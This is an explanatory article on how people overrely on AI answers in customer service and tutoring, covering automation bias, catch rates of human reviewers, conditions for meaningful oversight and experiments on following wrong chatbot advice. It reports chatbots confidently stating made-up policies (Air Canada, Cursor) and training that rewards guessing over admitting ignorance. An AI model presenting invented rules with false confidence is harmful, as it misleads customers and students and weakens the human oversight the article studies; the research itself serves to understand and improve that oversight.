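# Overreliance on AI answers in customer service and education, and its effect on human oversight

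## What overreliance is and when human oversight is meaningful

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) happens when a person accepts or acts on incorrect output from an AI system. Psychologists studied the same behaviour in the 1990s among people who worked with flight computers. It has since become an everyday concern because companies use chatbots to answer customers and schools use them to tutor students. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person can notice, correct or stop what an AI system does. How much protection oversight gives depends on who can see a mistake and when.

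In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that travellers could buy a ticket first and claim the lower fare within 90 days. The answer linked to Air Canada's policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

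*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes fairly fully who might have caught the chatbot's mistake. Moffatt could have opened the link in the chatbot's answer. An airline employee gave Moffatt the approximate discounted fare by telephone on the day of the chat, but there is no evidence that they discussed the timing of claims. Another employee recognised the mistake 89 days after the chat, once Moffatt had sent in a screenshot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt the fare difference of 650.88 dollars, plus interest and fees.

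An AI tutor can fail a student without giving false information. One type of failure in *EduWild* (2026), a study of 900 real conversations with chatbots that teachers had configured, is that the chatbot does not diagnose a learner's mistake in a calculation. For example, a student might write that three quarters of 60 is 40, get an encouraging reply and carry the 40 into the next step. The student has just made the mistake and so is unlikely to notice it. A teacher would spot it in seconds, but may not read the conversation until later, if at all.

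### Counting right and wrong acceptance

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting or ignoring an AI output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. In the invented example below, 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a person accepts 91 of the 100. Any real checker's record can be split into the same four boxes.

| | Answer is right (90) | Answer is wrong (10) |
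|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts (91)** | 84: appropriate reliance | 7: overreliance |
| **Person rejects (9)** | 6: underreliance | 3: appropriate reliance |

This person handles 87 of the 100 answers appropriately, fewer than the 90 they would have reached by accepting every answer without reading it. Checking can therefore lead to more mistakes if the checker rejects more good answers than bad ones and replaces them with false ones.

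Both failures can turn up in the same group of people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and left everyone free to search the web. Some participants checked every answer because they assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never felt a need to check. (Checking a right answer only costs time. It becomes underreliance in the strict sense when the person goes on to reject the answer.)

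Researchers define overreliance differently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also include giving an AI system a task it should not have been given, which is harder to count than a wrong answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone, which allows for a harmless middle case where the two are about equally good.

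If a student already believed the wrong answer and the AI tutor merely agreed, the table still counts this as overreliance, though the student would have been wrong anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used this simple count. Another ten used a 2023 method that looks at how people respond when their own judgement differs from the AI's advice. Participants typically answer alone, then see the advice and decide again, which separates the people whom the AI misled from those who were already wrong. This method is better in a laboratory, but a customer who asks about a refund rule usually has no first answer to compare, so the simple count is often the only measure available in customer service.

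### Trust is a belief and reliance is an action

People can accept a system's wrong answers without trusting it much. Trust is a belief or attitude about the system, while reliance is what a person does with its output. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in an experiment where participants checked AI-generated answers about science articles, and 30% of the answers were wrong. They measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by the share of answers participants accepted, and they separately scored whether participants' judgements were correct.

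How much people trust an AI is only loosely linked to how much they rely on it, because they also have other reasons to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time and reducing workload. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, add the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. A person may also have no alternative. For example, a customer who doubts a chatbot's answer late at night, when the telephone line has closed, may still have to act on it. Conversely, someone may say they trust a chatbot greatly and still look everything up. So a survey in which customers rate a chatbot's trustworthiness doesn't measure how many wrong answers they accept.

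### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. The idea came out of research on aviation and industrial control. Since the early 1980s, specialists in human performance had warned that automating most of a job leaves the operator to monitor the machine, with little practice for the rare moments when a person must step in. In the 1990s, a group around the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when the machine is wrong. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), dealt with cockpits, air traffic control and nuclear plants. In a later study of pilots who flew with computerised displays, they described the bias as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing".

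Overreliance takes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or recommendation without checking it, or despite other available information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. Moffatt's booking looks like a commission error, and the student who carries the 40 forward makes an omission error. A count of wrong outputs can easily miss omission errors, because it includes them only if someone counts the failure to flag a problem as an output.

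*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid did not announce six that needed a response, and for another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

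Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on their screen. Yet they did better over the whole session, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, so evidence of overreliance is not by itself a reason to remove a system.

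The same participants underestimated the accuracy of the aid's directives, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Too much trust in the aid's accuracy can therefore hardly be the whole explanation for their errors. Errors were more common among those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

The participants were students at a simulator, with no passengers or careers at stake, and the aid was far simpler than a chatbot. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

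### Four ways to arrange the checking

The cheapest arrangement leaves any checking of the output to the user. Air Canada's chatbot gave its answer directly to Moffatt, and nobody else checked it before the purchase. Most AI tutoring at home works the same way.

A company can instead have an employee approve each output. In customer service, the AI system drafts a reply, and a worker reads it and then sends, edits or discards it. A human tutor can similarly approve an AI's suggested hints before a student sees them. The main advantage is that a person has a chance to catch each error before it reaches the customer or student. However, this process is slow, and it may give the worker two conflicting jobs, because they must answer people quickly while questioning the drafts that help them do so.

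A supervisor can oversee far more conversations by taking over only some of them. The AI system talks to the customer directly, and the supervisor steps in after an escalation (a handover from the AI system to a person) or when something on a dashboard looks wrong. This oversight works only if the conversations that need attention reach the supervisor. If conversations are handed over only when the customer complains or the system signals doubt, the supervisor will miss a false policy that the system states confidently to a customer who has no reason to object.

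The last possibility is an audit, in which someone reads a sample of finished conversations. An audit cannot help a person whom an answer has already misled, but it can lead to a fix that keeps the same error from misleading others. Errors often come to light through complaints instead. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that in April 2025 a support bot at the software company Cursor told a developer that a subscription covered only one device, though no such policy existed. The claim had spread on two discussion sites by the time the company's co-founder, Michael Truell, corrected it.

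### When oversight is meaningful

Oversight is meaningful when someone with the information, skill, time, authority and motive to change the outcome does so when it matters. Naming a person as the overseer ensures little of this. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what a person needs to reduce a risk, and they arrive at similar requirements, proposing four necessary conditions.

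1. *Causal power.* The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
2. *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. For a service worker that means knowing the current refund policy, since a false draft can read as smoothly as a true one.
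3. *Self-control.* The person can pay attention, choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
4. *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to catch errors. Someone whose pay depends on replies per hour may prefer not to find any.

Whether reviewers meet the four conditions depends partly on how their job is designed, which is easy to get wrong. Accountability should make reviewers more careful, but if they must file a report after every override and none after an approval, Sterz and colleagues expect some to approve outputs they would otherwise have changed. Time pressure limits what reviewers can find out and, in extreme cases, leaves them no chance to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' work and argues that a motivating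 job makes good intentions more likely, though no interface can guarantee them.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. Their conditions describe the position a person is in, but a well-placed person can still miss things. The "does so when it matters" part therefore has to be measured, whatever definition of oversight a law adopts.

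On this account, customers are poorly placed to oversee a chatbot. Moffatt had some causal power, enough to postpone the purchase or not to fly, but none over what the chatbot would tell the next traveller. Moffatt's epistemic access was worse. The correct page was one click away, but Moffatt had no way to know which of two conflicting statements on the airline's website was true. The tribunal found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot and saw no explanation of why customers should have to double-check one part of the website against another. Customers have a motive to protect themselves and sometimes catch errors, but they have no role in supervising the system and usually know too little to do it well.

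A student is even less able than a customer to check an AI's answers, because students use a tutor to learn a subject they don't yet know. A student may also be torn between finishing the exercise and understanding it. Customers and students are best described as checkers of their own cases, and a company or school that counts them as its human oversight is relying on the people least equipped to provide it.

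### What gets past the checker

The effect of any checking arrangement comes down to one multiplication:

**errors that get through = AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

The catch rate is the share of the AI system's wrong outputs that the human checker detects and corrects. In the table above, the person rejected 3 of 10 wrong answers. If the person also corrected all three, the catch rate was 30%. Since 10% of all answers were wrong, 10% × 0.7 = 7% of all answers were wrong and got through. For the wrong directives in Skitka's experiment, the catch rate works out to about 35%.

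When a supervisor sees only some conversations, the overall catch rate is the share of wrong answers that occur in those conversations multiplied by the share of those answers the supervisor corrects. If the supervisor sees a fifth of the wrong answers and corrects 80% of those, the overall catch rate is 16%. An audit comes too late to help the first customer who gets a wrong answer, but it lowers the error rate for later customers.

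The two factors are not independent. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it then makes sense for people to turn their attention elsewhere. As a hypothetical example, if a company halved its chatbot's error rate from 10% to 5%, but its reviewers relaxed so much that their catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the share of answers with uncaught errors would stay at 4%. A better system will often be a net gain, but nobody can work out the size of the gain from the AI's accuracy alone.

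Companies can easily log the approval rate, which is the share of all AI outputs that a reviewer passes unchanged or nearly unchanged, but it is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. For example, two reviewers could each see 100 drafts, 10 of them wrong, and each approve 91, even though one rejects nine wrong drafts and lets a single error through while the other rejects nine good drafts and lets all ten errors through. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to experiments that report only how often people agree with an AI system.

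An approval rate is more useful once someone has measured the error rate separately. If 10% of drafts are wrong and reviewers approve 97%, they are approving at least 7 wrong drafts in every 100 they review. To find the actual number, someone other than the reviewer has to identify which drafts were wrong.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Worries about overreliance often combine three claims. The most modest is that people accept wrong answers, which experiments with ordinary users can test directly. Moffatt's case is an example, but it is not evidence about professional reviewers, because no reviewer checked the chatbot's answers before they reached the customer.

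A stronger claim is that appointed reviewers stop catching errors. Showing this requires comparing catch rates for the same kind of reviewer at different times, on the reviewer's real work. There is little such evidence. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices, and they describe the development of reliance over time as under-explored. In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as individuals, which gives some reason for concern about adding people as a safeguard. But the second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, and no one's job was review alone.

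Counts of real incidents also do not separate the two claims. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that cases of overreliance had risen as AI spread. They counted cases of reliance without adequate "verification, supervision, or critical evaluation", which would include both an inattentive supervisor and a customer who believed a chatbot.

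Another claim is that organisations remove the reviewers. This is a decision about staffing and workflow, and organisations could make it even where reviewers catch nearly everything, because reviewers cost money. Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the long-term risks in healthcare, where departments might reorganise around AI systems and reduce human oversight, but they do not measure how often it occurs. Testing the claim would require records of who reviewed what before and after a system arrived. Approval rates may connect this claim to the failure of reviewers. A manager who sees reviewers pass 99% of drafts has an apparent reason to do without them, but the rate could be that high because the AI system is excellent or because the reviewers no longer read the drafts.

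## Why people stop checking and how often they accept wrong answers

People who stop checking an AI system often have a decent reason, because checking takes time and usually turns up nothing. A check pays for itself only when

**chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check**

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives wrong answers 2% of the time, a customer who checks would find 70% of the errors, and acting on an error costs the customer £50. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.7 × £50 = £0.70 to the customer. If it takes three minutes and the customer's time is worth £15 an hour, it costs £0.75, so the customer is slightly better off accepting the answer unchecked. The same error might cost the company £500 in refunds, complaint handling and lost business, which would make the check worth £7 to the company, more than nine times what it costs the customer.

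The company may therefore need to check answers that the customer has no reason to check. An employee who reviews the answers also has a weak incentive to check them carefully, since the employee spends the three minutes checking but someone else usually bears the £500 cost of a mistake.

The rule also implies an error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile, about 2.1% for this customer and 0.2% for the company. If the chatbot's error rate fell from 3% to 2%, a customer following the rule would go from checking every answer to checking none. People can also check less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested partial checking with an AI model as the reviewer. The model could look up lines of company accounts to find errors planted in AI-written drafts. One lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. If people get similar results, a quick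 check can still be worthwhile when the error rate is too low to justify a full one.

Few people make this calculation, and they would need numbers they don't have. Earlier experiments reviewed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check. The experiments also found that people overestimate what language models know, which makes checking seem less worthwhile than it is.

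People can be slow to correct this overestimate. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its answers, while unverified use gives them a noisier and more favorable impression. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but it fits Moffatt's case, in which the chatbot's answer seemed fine until the airline refused the refund.

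Checking an everyday chatbot's answer can take little effort. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that users can look a fact up elsewhere, ask again or request an explanation, whereas people using many older decision aids had no independent way to check at the time. Some users may therefore check answers out of habit, regardless of how much they trust the chatbot. But the easiest checks can also be the weakest. If a chatbot has the refund rule wrong, its explanation may well repeat the mistake.

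### Rare errors are easier to miss

Someone who keeps checking can still get worse at catching errors as they become rarer. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

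Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of searches for rare and common targets from 29 publications. People were about as good at telling targets from other objects when targets were rare, but they required more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the published average may be too high. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

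Lapses of attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

Adding more checkers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examined people who label images to train AI systems. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. Combining several people's judgements by majority vote made the miss rate worse, because voting amplifies errors that most voters make.

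*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the rare-target effect to people who verify AI output and concludes that highly accurate output can take more effort to verify. This conclusion extrapolates from pictures to text. Checking text differs from looking for a knife in a picture of a suitcase, because a reviewer who knows the refund policy may spot a false rule at once, while one who doesn't will miss it however common such errors are.

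Caruso and colleagues found that the rare-target effect was much stronger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which rarely happens to people reviewing chatbot replies. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead counted more things as targets as real ones became scarce. A reviewer who did that would start rejecting sound drafts. The rare-target effect is therefore a good reason to expect lower catch rates as AI improves, but a company can't use it to predict how much lower they will be.

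### Effort can fall as the aid improves

An older experiment tested whether people work less hard when their AI aid is more accurate. Dell'Acqua's paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, begins with a mathematical model of a recruiter who must accept or reject a job candidate. The recruiter can make an effort, which guarantees the right decision, or follow the machine's signal, which points to the right decision with probability p. If a right decision is worth 1 and making the effort reduces the payoff by C, effort yields 1 − C and relying on the machine yields p. The recruiter therefore makes the effort only when p is below 1 − C.

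With C = 0.1, for example, the recruiter reads the application only when the machine leaves them less than 90% sure. When the machine is more precise, more cases exceed that threshold, and the recruiter misses the errors among them because they don't read those applications. In the model, decisions are perfect if the machine is perfect, or if it is useless and the recruiter does all the work. Accuracy is lower in between. This result depends on effort always succeeding, and Dell'Acqua accepts that if effort could fail, a useless machine would no longer match a perfect one.

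Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability, which a standardised test had already measured. Some recruiters had no aid. Others received recommendations from a prediction algorithm, not a chatbot, that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or practically perfect. They knew roughly how accurate it was.

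Recruiters with the 85% algorithm followed it about 74% of the time, and those with the 75% algorithm about 53%. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent around 30 seconds on each application, compared with 19 seconds for those with the better one and 20 seconds for those with no aid. The better algorithm therefore barely reduced the time recruiters spent, and most of the difference between the two groups came from the extra time spent by those with the weaker one.

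The effect on accuracy is less certain. Recruiters decided correctly about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the weaker algorithm and 74% with the better one, and the last two figures do not differ significantly. The weaker algorithm's advantage was borderline significant only when the score also counted recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this advantage would replicate and notes that the 85% algorithm would have done much better without a recruiter.

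Recruiters with the better algorithm seem to have accepted more wrong recommendations than those with the weaker one, a difference that doesn't show in overall accuracy. Because each decision had only two options, the number of wrong recommendations accepted can be roughly estimated from recruiters' accuracy and how often they followed the algorithm. Per 100 applications, recruiters with the better algorithm accepted about 7 of its 15 wrong recommendations, while those with the weaker one accepted only 1 or 2 of 25. The second group lost most of this advantage by rejecting more good recommendations, about 23 compared with 18. These are estimates from regression averages, as Dell'Acqua does not report the two kinds of mistake separately.

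A company that upgrades its chatbot could send out more errors than before. If 10% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 2% of drafts go out wrong. If the upgrade cuts the error rate to 4% but reviewers then catch only 40% of the errors, 2.4% of drafts go out wrong. With the upgrade, fewer wrong drafts go out only if reviewers still catch more than half of the errors.

Higher volume can also outweigh a lower error rate. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

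### How often people follow a wrong chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how people respond to wrong answers from a chatbot they are free to ignore. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's reasoning with little independent thought. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, including a small online replication.

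Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The survey page included a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants could consult it as much as they liked, or not at all, and typed in their own answers.

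| | Correct when working alone | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when the chatbot was wrong | Followed the wrong answer after opening the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

People followed 73.2% of the AI's wrong answers across all three studies, including the groups with time limits or rewards. They rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and in the other 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. Reports of this work also give a figure of 79.8%, which comes from Study 1 alone, a laboratory study of 359 people.

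Both figures count only trials in which the participant opened the chat, so neither means that three quarters of people believe whatever a chatbot tells them. Of the Study 1 trials in which the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants opened the chat in about 53% and followed its error in roughly 42%.

The chatbot did not cause all of these errors, either. Many people would have reached the same answer without it, and participants who didn't have it got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Experiments on matching photographs of faces also include errors that people would have made without AI. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who decided before seeing it had already made the same mistake about 26% of the time.

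The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8% figure. If the whole fall came from trials in which people opened the chat, accuracy on those trials fell by about 27 points. That is still a large loss from an optional tool, though much smaller than 79.8% suggests.

The chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, average confidence was 77% among participants with access to it and 65% among those without, although about half its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly when participants received more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

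Study 2 gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. This cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). The time limit had a greater effect on whether people found the right answer after rejecting wrong advice. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's error and found the right answer 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but failed to find the right answer 13.8% of the time. A hurried reviewer may suspect that a reply is wrong but lack the time to work out the right one.

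In Study 3, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, about twice the 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. Because the study changed pay and feedback together, it is unclear which helped.

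Reward and feedback protected people less than the doubled rejection rate suggests, because they also improved scores when people worked alone. Rewarded participants scored 64.2% without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was wrong, a gap of about 19 points, compared with about 12 points for participants without rewards. Each person attempted only one puzzle alone, so the increase in the gap may not be real, but the results give no sign that the gap shrank.

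People quickly learn from feedback that a chatbot is unreliable when half its answers are wrong. At work, if only 2% were wrong, the feedback would nearly always confirm that accepting the answer was fine. Similar feedback makes people miss rare targets more often in visual search.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Checking often starts when someone notices that they don't know the answer. A customer who is unsure of a refund rule may call the company, and a student who is stuck may ask a teacher. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether being able to ask an AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. For most of the studies, they recruited only people in the United States.

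In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

In the experiment behind the most widely quoted result, 310 people took part. Those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and those who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. This compares two groups and does not track the same people before and after they got a chatbot. The size of the difference varied between experiments, mainly because the groups without AI behaved differently:

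| | Declined without AI | Declined with AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so some participants with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In Study 2, average confidence in the answers was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

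Participants in those groups lost nothing by typing in the AI's answer, even if it was wrong. Other participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under those rules, answering pays only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, participants with AI and money at stake still declined 2% of the time and were right on 17% of questions. That works out to an average loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people who had the same stakes but no AI.

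Money helped a little in Study 3, where a reminder of the stakes appeared with every question. People with AI asked for advice less often and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on declining, but none of their three tests supported this. They conclude that AI affects people's willingness to hold back an answer, not their ability to do so.

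### How far the laboratory results carry

In all these experiments, the AI made far more errors than a company would tolerate. The chatbot was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and nearly always in the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. Newer models answered many of the film questions correctly, although all three that the researchers checked failed on the hardest one.

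The objection is sound for the total amount of harm. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time and people accept 80% of its errors, only 1.6% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. The objection is weaker against the acceptance rates themselves. People who meet an error on every other question have more reason to be careful than people who meet one in fifty, so the acceptance rate in everyday use could well be higher. It could also be lower, because Shaw and Nave planted unusually tempting errors, while some everyday errors are absurd enough for anyone to notice. The 80% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a refund chatbot.

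The stakes were also low, at twenty cents per puzzle. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, another face-matching study, found that performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong, but it acknowledges that mistakes had no consequences for participants, who may have had little reason to look closely.

People with much more to lose, such as lawyers who face court sanctions, also fail to check AI answers. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,400 cases in three years in which courts dealt with AI errors. Some lawyers filed more invented citations after a court had warned them, so the threat of sanctions is not always enough. The database cannot show how often lawyers make this mistake, because it leaves out the filings they checked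 properly and includes people who represented themselves.

Scientific American also describes a simulation in which participants judged whether people in images were civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants' first judgements were mostly accurate, but they usually reversed them when the robot disagreed. Nobody was in danger, though the researchers believe participants took the task seriously.

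Puzzles and film trivia also differ greatly from a billing dispute. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" but not a complete picture of everyday AI use, and that field studies should come next. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that few studies have directly examined how consumers treat false answers from company chatbots in real settings. The way an answer is presented, including its tone and apparent confidence, may also affect the results.

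Some people rely on AI too little. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which users hesitated to accept predictions that were much more accurate than human ones. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the near-perfect algorithm knew it was right more than 99% of the time but still overruled it in about 15% of cases, almost always wrongly. Training such people to be more suspicious would make their decisions worse. However, underreliance does not cancel out overreliance, because a customer who gets a bad answer from one reviewer is not helped when another reviewer rejects good ones.

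The strongest objection is that following a usually reliable adviser is rational. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender can be the best choice when the system is better than the person, and their results support this. In Study 1, the chatbot was wrong half the time, but participants who had it still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those without it. If people's behaviour stayed the same, they would do as well as those without a chatbot even if it were right only about 36% of the time.

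Accepting every answer from a highly accurate system may be reasonable for a customer or student who only wants the right answer. But a reviewer's job is to catch the errors that remain. If the system is 98% accurate, a reviewer who accepts every draft will be right 98% of the time and catch none of the errors.

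## How the wording and manner of an AI answer affect checking

A reader who can't tell whether an answer is true has to judge it partly by how it sounds. This works fairly well with people, since a shop assistant who doesn't know the refund rule will often hesitate. But a chatbot can describe a nonexistent rule as smoothly as a real one. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, argue that users take a consistent tone and an orderly structure as signs of expertise, and so accept suggestions with little scrutiny.

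The evidence on fluency is mostly indirect. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, 47 people wrote about a short story, and those who saw a finished AI text wrote answers closer to it in wording and sentiment. The AI texts contained no errors, so this experiment measured influence, not overreliance.

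### Why chatbots sound sure

Training helps to explain the confident tone. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a paper by OpenAI researchers which found that a model's training score is the same for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. A penalty for wrong answers, like the one in some of Marcoccia and colleagues' film-question experiments, would make such an unlikely guess score worse on average than "I don't know".

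### What makes an expression of doubt useful

A speaker is well calibrated if they are right as often as their stated confidence implies, for example on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 14 wrong. It uses "I'm sure" to mean 95% confidence and "I'm not sure" to mean 50%, and the results bear this out:

| | Answer is right (86) | Answer is wrong (14) |
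|---|---|---|
| **"I'm sure" (80)** | 76 | 4 |
| **"I'm not sure" (20)** | 10 | 10 |

Someone who checks only the 20 doubtful answers will find 10 of the 14 errors, if every check succeeds. Someone who checks 20 answers at random would find about 3. At three minutes a check, either set of checks would take an hour.

The chatbot's expressions of doubt are useful because they accompany 71% of the wrong answers and only 12% of the right ones. If the chatbot said "I'm not sure" every time, the phrase wouldn't help readers choose which answers to check, and finding 10 errors would take about 71 checks, or more than three and a half hours. A hedge on every answer can still make people more careful in general, which helps if they started out thinking that the chatbot was never wrong.

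To help people choose which answers to check, a chatbot's confidence must discriminate as well as be calibrated, meaning that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A chatbot that put its confidence at 86% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated over these 100 questions but useless for choosing what to check. Researchers often measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The chatbot in the table scores about 0.80.

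### What models know and what users think they know

The probability that a language model assigns to its answer is often a useful indication of whether the answer is right, but users don't normally see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with estimates from people who had read only the question and the model's explanation.

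The experiments had 301 participants, who judged 40 questions each. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered academic multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models' accuracy was only 50% to 63%.

On the scale where 0.5 is chance, the models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

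A second experiment with 179 of the participants varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. The explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual probability. For all three models, each step up in stated certainty made people more confident in the answer.

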